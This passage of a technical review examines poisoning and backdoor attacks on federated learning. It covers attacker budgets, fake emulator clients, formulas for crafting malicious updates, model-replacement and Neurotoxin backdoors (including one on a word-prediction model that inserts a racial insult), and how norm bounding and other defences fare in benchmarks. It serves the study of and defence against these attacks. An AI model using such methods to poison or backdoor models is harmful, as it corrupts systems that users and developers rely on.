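The limit is lower for model poisoning than for data poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device, whereas anyone can feed bad data to their own phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow the attacker more poisoned examples than earlier researchers did. If the server weights updates by the number of examples, a client with 100 times the usual amount of data would have about half the total weight in a round of 100 clients, unless the server limits how many examples it counts from each client.

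The limits on M come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop in 2020. They are informed estimates, not based on counts of hacked clients. They make sense only for large systems, because in a system with 1,000 clients, a single phone is 0.1% of the total, which is ten times the limit for model poisoning.

Researchers have been slow to adopt these ranges. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) aims for practical conditions but allows the attacker up to 10% of the clients. Its attack changes the order in which a client trains on its own, unaltered data. The paper classifies this as data poisoning, for which 10% is 100 times the limit, but the attack requires control over the training software, so the stricter limit seems more appropriate. *XFED* (2026) simulates a reasonably large cross-device system, with 10,000 clients and 100 per round, but tests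 no malicious share below 1%. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) makes 20% of clients malicious. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a defence for any malicious share below half. That ceiling is reasonable for a defence, because one that stops a large group of malicious clients should also stop a small one, whereas an attack that succeeds with a large group may fail with a small one.

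Chen and colleagues call it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients. This is far above the limits of Shejwalkar and colleagues, perhaps because of the size of the simulation. With 100 clients, the smallest share an attacker can control is 1%, and simulating a share of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 clients.

### What a hacked phone costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues justify their low limits by what it would cost an attacker to control phones. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock their operating systems, rent access to already hacked phones, or build a new network of hacked phones by compromising a popular app.

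Gboard, Google's keyboard, has about a billion installations. At $25 per phone, an attacker would have to spend $5 billion to control a fifth of them and $2.5 million to control 0.01%. In the million-client system, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500, and 0.1% would cost $25,000. The price of phones therefore makes the earlier assumptions unrealistic for Gboard, but it does not keep an attacker below 0.01% in a smaller system.

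The argument then has to rest on the other obstacles, which are harder to estimate. The attacker must evade anti-malware software and Android's integrity checks, and may need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with so many hacked phones could make money more directly, by stealing passwords, faking clicks on advertisements or demanding ransoms. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants the model itself to fail. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company might want to make a competitor's model slightly worse. They also consider an insider at the app's developer, who could plausibly control at least 10% of the clients. That insider could probably control the server as well, which makes it a different kind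 of attack.

### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to hack any phones. Cao and Gong propose creating fake clients with Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer. One machine can run many of them, and the attacker has full control over each and no anti-malware software to evade. The fake clients have no real data, but the attack doesn't need any. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and in every round each selected fake client sends

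λ(w′ − w_t)

where w_t is the current shared model and λ is a large number. All the fake clients thus pull the model in the same direction, towards w′, round after round. Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine clients and added fake ones equal to between 1% and 25% of that number.

Mozaffari and colleagues assume that access to a hacked device, such as a traffic camera or router, costs $1, and that one in 100 such devices runs the target application. To get 100 compromised clients with real data, an attacker therefore has to buy access to 10,000 devices for $10,000, whereas 100 fake clients cost $100. The researchers also propose a hybrid attack that compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make the fake clients' updates more convincing. Three compromised clients and 97 fake ones cost $300. In tests on small colour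 images with a tenth of the clients malicious, a $500 hybrid attack did nearly as much damage as one with 100 compromised clients.

These prices are assumptions, but their ratio matters more than their exact values. Fake clients enlarge the population, so an attacker would need about 111,000 of them to make up 10% of a system with a million genuine clients. At $1 each, they would cost about $111,000, while compromising 100,000 genuine clients at $100 each would cost $10 million. If a system accepts fake clients, 0.01% is far too low a limit on the share an attacker could control.

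Whether a system accepts fake clients depends mainly on attestation, a check that a device and its software are genuine. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, uses Android's attestation, and *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a similar check at Apple. *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for developers who want to add federated learning to their own apps, can check devices through services from Google and Huawei. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and say that a provider who cannot do so should fix that before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree about Gboard and Siri, but think that applications built on third-party code or insecure platforms are vulnerable. The two groups therefore disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because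 they have different systems in mind. However, the Google and Apple papers don't report how often somebody gets past the checks, and the Google paper claims only "some protection" against compromised devices.

Other entry rules can help or hurt the attacker. *FLINT* (2023), another platform, lets developers select devices by the age and reputation of the user's account. This makes new fake accounts useless, but it also shrinks the pool of eligible clients. If only 100,000 of a million clients qualify and the attacker's 100 devices are among them, M rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. An attacker can also increase their share of the available devices by keeping their phones idle, charging and on wi-fi all day. Google's older Gboard system limited this advantage by letting each device contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. In the newer design that Daly and colleagues describe, phones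 no longer compute updates, so a hacked phone cannot send an arbitrary one. It could presumably still upload corrupted data.

### When one client is a large share

The low limits on the share of clients an attacker could realistically control don't apply to small federations. In a group of ten hospitals of equal size, each hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. An attacker who controls just one hospital therefore has 1,000 times the limit for model poisoning on phones.

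Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical here because the organisations are bound by contract, professionals maintain their software, and a participant who cheats risks criminal liability. None of these reasons depends on the number of clients. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay unnoticed throughout training, which is harder than stealing a copy of its data.

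This argument is sensible for outsiders and for organisations as a whole, but less convincing for an employee who already runs the hospital's training software. That person doesn't need to break in and can act without the employer's knowledge. The size of the federation offers no protection against such an insider, though contracts and the threat of prosecution may be a deterrent.

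## Experiments on poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy

The damage an attacker can do to a model's accuracy depends on their share of the clients, the updates they send and the rule the server uses to combine updates. The best-known attacks greatly reduced accuracy in tests where about a fifth of the clients were malicious. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks with much smaller shares of malicious clients, a simple limit on the length (norm) of each update prevented nearly all the damage.

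### How the attacks craft an update

Label flipping is the simplest attack and requires no access to the training software. The attacker gives their own examples wrong labels and lets the client train as usual. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested a version that changes each label l to L − 1 − l, where L is the number of classes. With handwritten digits, this labels every 0 as a 9 and every 1 as an 8.

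Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened label flipping in two ways. They trained a stand-in for the shared model and gave each example the label to which the stand-in assigned the lowest probability. They also chose the number of flipped examples to suit the server's aggregation rule. Training on more flipped examples makes the update larger and more harmful, which works well against plain averaging, but Multi-Krum discarded most of these updates unless the client used only about ten flipped examples.

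In the other attacks, the attacker writes the update directly. Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, and the eight honest ones send updates of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the other two were also honest and sent 0 and 0.1, the average would be 0.05, as would a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. But the attacker controls these two clients and wants to push the parameter down.

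**A Little Is Enough.** Defences usually look for updates that are far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, therefore kept each malicious value within the normal spread of honest ones. For every parameter j, the attacker calculates the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the honest values, and all malicious clients send

μ_j + z σ_j

or the same distance below the mean. The attacker doesn't need to see other clients' updates, because the compromised clients can compute honest updates on their own data and estimate μ_j and σ_j from those.

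The attacker should choose the largest multiple z that still leaves some honest clients further out. With n clients, m of them malicious, the attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m such honest clients to make the malicious value the median. In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious, so s = 2. They use the z below which a normal distribution has (50 − 2)/50 = 96% of its values, which is 1.75. This is slightly too high, because only 26 of the clients are honest and two of them must lie beyond z. The formula in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues corrects for this and gives about 1.43.

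In the ten-client example, the honest values have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.23. With z = 1, both malicious clients send −0.18, which is less extreme than two of the honest values.

**The attack by Fang and colleagues.** This attack first works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, and then pushes it the other way. Let s_j be 1 if parameter j would rise and −1 if it would fall. Against Krum, one malicious client sends the model

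w′ = w_t − λs

where w_t is the current shared model. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum selects w′. The other malicious clients send almost identical models to give w′ close neighbours. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, Krum compares each model with its 78 nearest neighbours, and 19 of those are practically the same as w′.

Against the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest one, such as −0.4 and −0.5 in the example. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values, so it discards both malicious values but keeps the honest −0.3 and −0.2, which it would otherwise have dropped. It still drops the honest 0.3 and 0.4, which moves the result from 0.05 to −0.05.

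**The attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.** In 2021, these two researchers proposed starting from the average honest update ∇ᵇ and moving away from it as far as the defence allows:

∇′ = ∇ᵇ + γω

Here ω is a harmful direction, such as the reverse of ∇ᵇ, and γ is the largest multiple that still gets past the defence. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the server uses can choose γ by the Min-Max rule, which keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the example, those two are 0.7 apart and the higher one is 0.4, so the malicious update can go as low as 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. A variant called Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the squared distances between the malicious update and the honest ones.

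**Projected gradient ascent.** Shejwalkar and colleagues designed this attack for their retest. The malicious client runs training in reverse, stepping in the direction that increases the model's error on correctly labelled data:

w ← w + η ∇ℓ(w; b)

It then adjusts the length of the update to suit the defence. Against norm bounding, it scales the update so that its norm equals the threshold. Against Multi-Krum, it searches for the largest multiple at which the server still selects all the malicious updates. If the threshold in the example is 0.5, both malicious clients send −0.5, and norm bounding leaves all ten updates unchanged.

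| Attack | The two malicious clients send | Average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 1 | −0.18 each | 0.004 | −0.03 |
| Fang and colleagues | −0.4 and −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Min-Max | −0.3 each | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Gradient ascent, threshold 0.5 | −0.5 each | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The two malicious clients cannot push the trimmed mean below −0.05, whatever they send, but they can push a plain average without a threshold as low as they like. The A Little Is Enough attack shifts the plain average less than the trimmed mean, however, because the plain average includes all eight honest values along with the malicious ones, while the trimmed mean keeps only four of the honest values.

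The share of clients the attacker controls matters more than the choice of attack. If the two malicious clients were among 2,000 clients instead of ten, and the honest ones still averaged 0.05, the gradient ascent attack in the last row would lower the overall average only to 0.049.

### Where the original attacks succeeded

Fang and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. Each client trained for a single step. When the attacker saw only the data on the malicious clients, the error of a neural network on MNIST rose from 11% to 75% with Krum, from 6% to 28% with the median and from 6% to 14% with the trimmed mean. With the trimmed mean, the error rose far more on images of colorectal tissue, from 17% to 69%. Label flipping by the same 20 clients was much weaker. On MNIST it did no harm with Krum, but raised the error by one percentage point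 with the trimmed mean and ten with the median.

Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients with identically distributed data. Their model's original accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 59.6%. With about 20% of clients malicious, it lost 66% of that accuracy with Krum, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. They call it ironic that using no defence worked best, but they don't recommend plain averaging, because a single client can ruin the average by sending an enormous update.

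The paper's tests did not follow its own formula for z. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula gives about 0.6, but the MNIST test used 1.5. The CIFAR-10 test used 1, with even fewer malicious clients. The high accuracy losses therefore don't show how well the attack works when z stays within the range that is supposed to avoid detection.

Many of the most dramatic results in both papers are for Krum, which is a poor choice even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on non-IID data with no malicious clients, and it reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging but only 46.9% with Krum. An operator would notice this loss in the first trial and choose another aggregation rule. In the same test, norm bounding and the trimmed mean did not reduce accuracy, and Multi-Krum reduced it by 0.4 points.

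### The retest with realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the attacks on three classification tasks. FEMNIST consists of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, and they split each person's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

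| Dataset | No attack | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 76.4% | 85.3% |

They conclude that even undefended averaging is "highly robust" in large systems. This is reasonable for data poisoning but not for model poisoning, where accuracy losses of nine or ten points would ruin many products.

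The size of the losses is also unclear. In the same paper's results section, model poisoning lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by only about two points rather than ten, and data poisoning lowered it by about five rather than two. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 figure is puzzling as well, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Presumably each selected client had a 0.01% chance of being malicious.

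Recording the best accuracy from any round also makes plain averaging look better than it is. Since one malicious update wrecks the model, the recorded accuracy is essentially what the model had reached before the server first picked a malicious client. The FEMNIST run had 500 rounds with 50 clients each, or 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server picks one 2.5 times on average, usually for the first time within the first 200 rounds. By then, the model has already done most of its learning.

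The experiment shows only that a large system can reach good accuracy before the attacker gets a turn. A longer run would give the attacker more chances, so the result is not evidence that averaging withstands the attack.

The results with a defence are much more convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against all the attacks described above. At the shares of malicious clients they consider practical, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, which is 100 times their limit for model poisoning, most drops in accuracy were below one point.

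A longer experiment tested whether an attacker could do more damage over time. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With norm bounding, they lowered accuracy by less than five points. A loss close to five points would be noticeable, but the attacker controlled ten times the practical share of clients and had far more rounds than in the main tests.

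Norm bounding is still the most attractive of the three for a large system because it takes so little computation. The server only measures the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. The more elaborate rules also don't always protect better. When Shejwalkar and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 10%, the model trained on FEMNIST lost more accuracy with the trimmed mean than with norm bounding.

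The claim that large systems are robust holds if they use norm bounding or something similar. This is a mild condition, and a system that clips updates for differential privacy already meets it. But operators can't assume that their systems do. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use.

A cap on the number of examples per client is an even simpler remedy for data poisoning. It would stop most of the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, provided that the attacker cannot tamper with the software that enforces it. In the main tests, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 flipped examples, although honest clients had on average only about 20 examples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited malicious clients to 100 times the honest average, the accuracy losses on both datasets were negligible, even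 with plain averaging and 1% of clients malicious.

For the cross-silo setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations, each training on data from many users, some of whom supplied examples with flipped labels. The effect was negligible even with plain averaging, whether these users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. This is reassuring for a bank whose customers might submit false data. The experiment does not cover a bank that writes its own malicious updates, because the researchers ruled out that attack by argument and did not test it.

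### Attackers with 5% or more of the clients

Later papers have reported larger losses in accuracy, but with many more malicious clients. One of them presents BadSampler, the data-ordering attack by Liu and colleagues. In its simpler version, the malicious client uses a stand-in model to find the examples with the highest error and trains only on those. The other version chooses the examples by reinforcement learning, with a reward for increasing the error on held-out data. The shared model gradually loses accuracy on ordinary examples. The attack is hard for defences to detect because the updates come from real training on real data.

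Liu and colleagues tested an attack in a system of 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with 10 clients taking part in each round. Without a defence, the attack lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network by 19.3 points, from 59.1% to 39.8%. Ordinary label flipping lowered it by only 1.9 points in the same test. A larger network, ResNet-18, lost up to 10.7 points. The attack still worked against several defences, lowering the small network's accuracy by about 10 points with the trimmed mean and 9 with Krum.

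These losses are substantial, but they don't contradict the retest, because a malicious share of 10% is far above the retest's practical limits. When Liu and colleagues halved the share to 5%, the loss fell from 19.3 points to 8.6. If the loss kept shrinking in proportion to the share, it would be about 0.2 points at a share of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues didn't test norm bounding. The attack may also be easier to notice than they suggest, since accuracy on the training data fell from 64% to 49% without a defence.

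BadSampler shows that checking for odd-looking updates isn't enough when a tenth of the clients are malicious. One of the defences it partly defeated was FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own. FLTrust gives a client's update more weight the closer its direction is to that of the server's update, and ignores any that point the opposite way. BadSampler still lowered accuracy by 9 points, perhaps because training on difficult examples produces updates that point in a broadly plausible direction.

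The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest of the three comparisons. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and with one or several local steps. All clients take part in every round. In the runs with several local steps, 4 of the 20 clients are malicious. The table shows the average accuracy under model poisoning for plain averaging and seven of the defences.

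| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged over all the defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Norm bounding helps but is no longer sufficient. It outperformed Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on both datasets, which agrees with what Shejwalkar and colleagues found for FEMNIST with 10% of clients malicious. DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed together with their attack, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it.

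Simple attacks sometimes did as much harm as sophisticated ones. On CIFAR-10, sending random noise lowered the average accuracy to 50.3%, about as much as the attack by Fang and colleagues, which took 97 times as long as normal training in a separate timing test. A Little Is Enough barely had an effect, leaving accuracy at 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues blame the small z that the formula produces. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, their version of the formula gives a z of about 0.16, much less than the values Baruch and colleagues chose for their tests.

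The benchmark is of little use for judging a keyboard with millions of users because the share of clients that are malicious is too large. Even in a separate test that varied this share, the lowest was 5 clients out of 50, which is 1,000 times the practical limit for model poisoning. The benchmark is more relevant to a small group of organisations in which one or several members are malicious. Like the earlier teams, Zhang and colleagues tested only classifiers, the largest of which was ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters. Their results are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning language models, which are often hundreds of times larger.

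Such a group would have to worry about how much its members' data differ. When clients trained for one step at a time on IID data, the MNIST model's accuracy under the Min-Max attack averaged 87.2% across the defences. On non-IID data, the average was 27.6%, although the model reached 93.7% without an attack. Honest updates lie further apart when clients' data differ, so the Min-Max rule allows malicious updates to lie further from them too. Across all the model poisoning tests on non-IID data, only FLTrust kept average accuracy at about 80%, while DnC and norm bounding kept it at about 66%. But FLTrust needs clean data on the server, which hospitals may not be allowed to supply.

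## Experiments on backdoors

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor, so researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Early experiments reached 100%. Later results range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending largely on which inputs the attacker chose and whether honest clients had similar inputs.

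### One update that replaces the model

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a copy of the shared model on a mixture of normal and backdoored examples, producing a model X that performs well on both. The attacker then sends an update large enough that X survives the averaging and becomes the new shared model.

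In their version of federated learning, the server selects m of the n clients and computes

w_{t+1} = w_t + (η_s / n) · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_m)

where η_s is the server's learning rate. To make w_{t+1} equal X, the attacker, here client m, would have to send

Δ_m = (n / η_s)(X − w_t) − (Δ_1 + … + Δ_{m−1})

The attacker doesn't know the other clients' updates. But these tend to cancel out once the model has nearly converged, so the attacker can ignore them and send (n / η_s)(X − w_t).

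The test on CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, 10 of them in each round, and a server learning rate of 1, which gives a scaling factor of 100. Suppose a parameter is at 2.00 and the attacker wants 2.30. The attacker sends an update of 0.30 × 100 = 30. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.05, the server moves the parameter by 30.05 / 100 = 0.3005, to 2.3005. The word-prediction test used posts by about 80,000 Reddit users and a server learning rate of 800, so the factor was again about 100.

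A single malicious client in a single round raised the success rate to almost 100% in both tests, without affecting the model's ordinary accuracy. Corrupting the client's data without scaling the update had no effect in one round. When attackers took part repeatedly, 8 malicious clients among the 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50% on word prediction. Attackers who only corrupted their data needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) according to its results.

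Norm bounding blocks the one-client version because the attack depends on the update's length. If the model had only the one parameter and the threshold were 0.5, the server would shrink the attacker's update from 30 to 0.5. The parameter would then move to 2.0055, and the attacker would need about 60 rounds to reach 2.30, even if honest training did not undo any of the change.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues themselves tested clipping combined with noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. The backdoor still worked if at least 5% of the clients in the round were malicious, which means 50 attackers instead of one. They consider that many attackers realistic. They also object that clipping and noise strong enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy. This objection is reasonable for their settings, but others later found settings that reduced accuracy much less.

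### Cars that no honest client had seen

Each CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model classify one kind of car as a bird. The three kinds were green cars (30 training images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a striped wall (12). Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave none of these images to honest clients. They held back three images of each kind and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three. A success rate of 100% therefore means that the model classified every version of three photographs as a bird.

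This split removed the main obstacle to a backdoor, which is honest clients' training on similar images. If honest clients had such images, model replacement could still succeed briefly, because the server would adopt the attacker's model. But their training would start to weaken the backdoor in the next round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the model forgets a backdoor faster if honest clients have similar data.

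Their own results support this. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, which they attribute to honest clients having images more like green cars. In word prediction, backdoors triggered by common phrases also tended to fade faster. Backdoors triggered by rare phrases lasted longer because 94% of the model's parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own text.

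### Ordinary digits and a limit on length

Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Their attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s written by certain people. Most tests targeted the 7s of 30 people, about 300 images in total. Targeting more people made the attack harder, since the attacker had to cover more styles of handwriting while honest clients kept training the model on correctly labelled 7s.

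Their main test of norm bounding included one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. A threshold of 3 largely stopped the attack. It had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, because in most rounds 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise, much less than differential privacy normally requires, reduced the attack further.

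The attacker in these tests knew the threshold and trained within it. With a scaling factor of about 30 and a threshold of 3, the attacker's update could have a length of only 0.1 before scaling. Sun and colleagues nevertheless warned that a better attack might exist under the same limit, especially if the attacker could plan across several rounds. They tested only one dataset and a small network.

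*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On the handwritten digits, the undefended attack reached a success rate of about 88% after 300 rounds, and norm bounding with a threshold of 5 and weak noise reduced this to 16%. Norm bounding was less effective on text. The attack still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on three Reddit tasks with a threshold of 10, and 43% of the time on a collection of tweets with a threshold of 15. Looser thresholds may explain part of the difference, since the normal length of an update depends on the model. Still, an operator can't assume that a defence tuned on digits will work for a keyboard's language model.

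### Inputs that almost nobody has

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* by attacking rare inputs, or edge cases, which they define as inputs x whose probability P(x) in the data is at most some small number p. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. None of these examples were in the original training data, so honest clients had no data that would correct the model.

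The attacker used projected gradient descent to stay within the norm bound. Whenever training moves the local model w further than a distance δ from the shared model w_t, the attacker pulls it back to that distance:

w ← w_t + δ (w − w_t) / ‖w − w_t‖

Sun and colleagues had already tested a similar method. The rare inputs therefore probably explain most of the difference in results.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences on images and tweets, including norm bounding, Multi-Krum and weak noise, and a single attacker taking part in every tenth round got past all of them. Krum even helped the attacker, because whenever it chose the malicious update, it discarded all the honest ones, and the attacker no longer needed to scale its update. A weaker attacker who could only corrupt data got past norm bounding, but not past Krum or Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10.

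The most informative experiment gave some of the edge cases, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack became weaker in all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these cases rose from none to half and then to 90%, though it was still fairly strong at half. The results support Sun and colleagues' view that honest data protect the model. They also show that norm bounding can stop a backdoor that contradicts many clients' data, but is much less effective when hardly any clients have the targeted inputs.

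A backdoor on rare inputs affects few users, but they may all belong to the same minority. In one of the tests, the attacker mislabelled photographs of people in traditional ethnic dress. Rejecting unusual updates can hurt the same people. When Wang and colleagues gave images of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, Krum never selected their updates. Adding enough noise to stop the backdoor reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on other images.

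Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the network, a model has a backdoored version if small changes to its inputs can fool it. Their proof gives an upper bound on how far the parameters must move to produce that version. They also showed that checking a network for every possible backdoor is computationally intractable in the worst case. These results are a good reason not to expect a perfect test for backdoors. But the existence of a backdoored version doesn't mean that a few malicious clients can steer training to it.

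### Backdoors that outlast the attack

An attacker may lose access to training long before the developer releases the model. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to make backdoors last longer. Honest updates change some parameters much more than others, and a backdoor stored in the parameters that change most soon disappears. The attacker identifies these parameters from the previous round's combined update and avoids changing them.

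Suppose the last update changed four parameters by 0.90, 0.02, −0.40 and 0.01. An attacker who avoids the quarter of parameters that changed most sets their own gradient for the first parameter to zero and trains the backdoor into the other three. In a real network, avoiding the top 1% or so is enough to help, because a small number of parameters account for most of an update's length.

The main tests used a next-word prediction model and Reddit posts divided among 8,000 clients. The backdoor made the model complete phrases about people of a certain skin colour with an insult. Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured the backdoor's lifespan, meaning how many rounds its success rate stayed above 50% after the attack.

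| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| Three-word trigger, 100 clients per round | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

The server used norm bounding in every test, with the tightest threshold that did not interfere with normal training. The triggers were common words, so a backdoor does not always need rare inputs. In one comparison, weak noise shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, but this was still longer than the lifespan of the ordinary attack's backdoor, which fell from 17 rounds to 13.

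However, the attacker had unusually good access. In each of the first three tests in the table, one malicious client took part in 80 rounds, apparently in a row, and in the last test it took part in 150. Zhang, Panda and colleagues emphasise that this was a tiny share of all updates, 150 of 300,000 in the largest test. But if the server picked 10 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 37% of all devices to get into 99% of rounds. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive for a while after a concentrated attack, but not that someone with a few phones could carry out such an attack.

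Backdoor lifespans also make the timing of an attack important. A backdoor that lasts 120 rounds is a threat if the developer releases the model soon after the attack, but much less of one if training continues for a thousand rounds without attackers.

### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues also covered backdoors. The table shows average success across all its defences and data splits.

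| Attack | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge cases | 59.7% | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2% | 25.5% |

BadNets is the simplest of these attacks. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images, changes their labels and trains normally. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think it did well because it needs little tuning, whereas the more elaborate attacks have settings that work well on one dataset but not another. The comparison is slightly unfair to Neurotoxin, which is designed mainly to keep the backdoor working after the attacker leaves. Model replacement also reduced ordinary accuracy on MNIST to 69.9% on average, which an operator would notice.

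Norm bounding made almost no difference in this benchmark. Across all the attacks that used corrupted data, the average success rate on MNIST was 75.6% with norm bounding and 76.7% with plain averaging, compared with 32.5% with Multi-Krum and 18.8% with FLTrust. But the share of attackers was so large that none of them needed to send an update with a large norm.

Chen and colleagues tried to make conditions more realistic in their March 2026 retest. They built a testing framework called TFLlib and ran six backdoor attacks, including model replacement, edge cases, Neurotoxin and DBA, which divides the trigger pattern among several malicious clients. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. Attackers were not allowed to scale their updates. The data were uneven, slower devices trained for fewer epochs, and clients with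 poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates.

Success can swing widely from one round to the next, so a result from the final round may be luck. Chen and colleagues instead use the last tenth of the rounds. If a_t is the success rate after round t, and there are R rounds in that last tenth, their two measures are

BSA = (1/R) Σ a_t

BSV = √[(1/R) Σ (a_t − BSA)²]

BSA (backdoor specificity accuracy) is the mean success rate, and BSV measures its spread. Chen and colleagues call BSV a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. An attack that succeeds completely in half of these rounds and fails completely in the rest has a BSA of 50% and a BSV of 50 percentage points. An attack with a 50% success rate in every round has the same BSA but a BSV of zero. Chen and colleagues also calculate the mean and spread of ordinary accuracy, to reveal attacks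 that visibly damage the model.

When the data were IID and all devices and connections were equally good, several attacks had success rates near 100% on many datasets. Under the rougher conditions, success depended much more on the dataset. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, edge-case attacks remained effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did far worse at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, a table of shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that share. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 images, IMDB film reviews and AG News articles, although success on CIFAR-10 was often unstable.

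Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning. Their results do show that how well a backdoor works on images does not reliably predict how well it works on tabular data. Their broader conclusion is harder to accept, partly because their idealised condition is easier than the tests in some of the original papers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues already used uneven data in 2018, at the same setting (0.9) that Chen and colleagues call practical. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, which makes the data more uneven.

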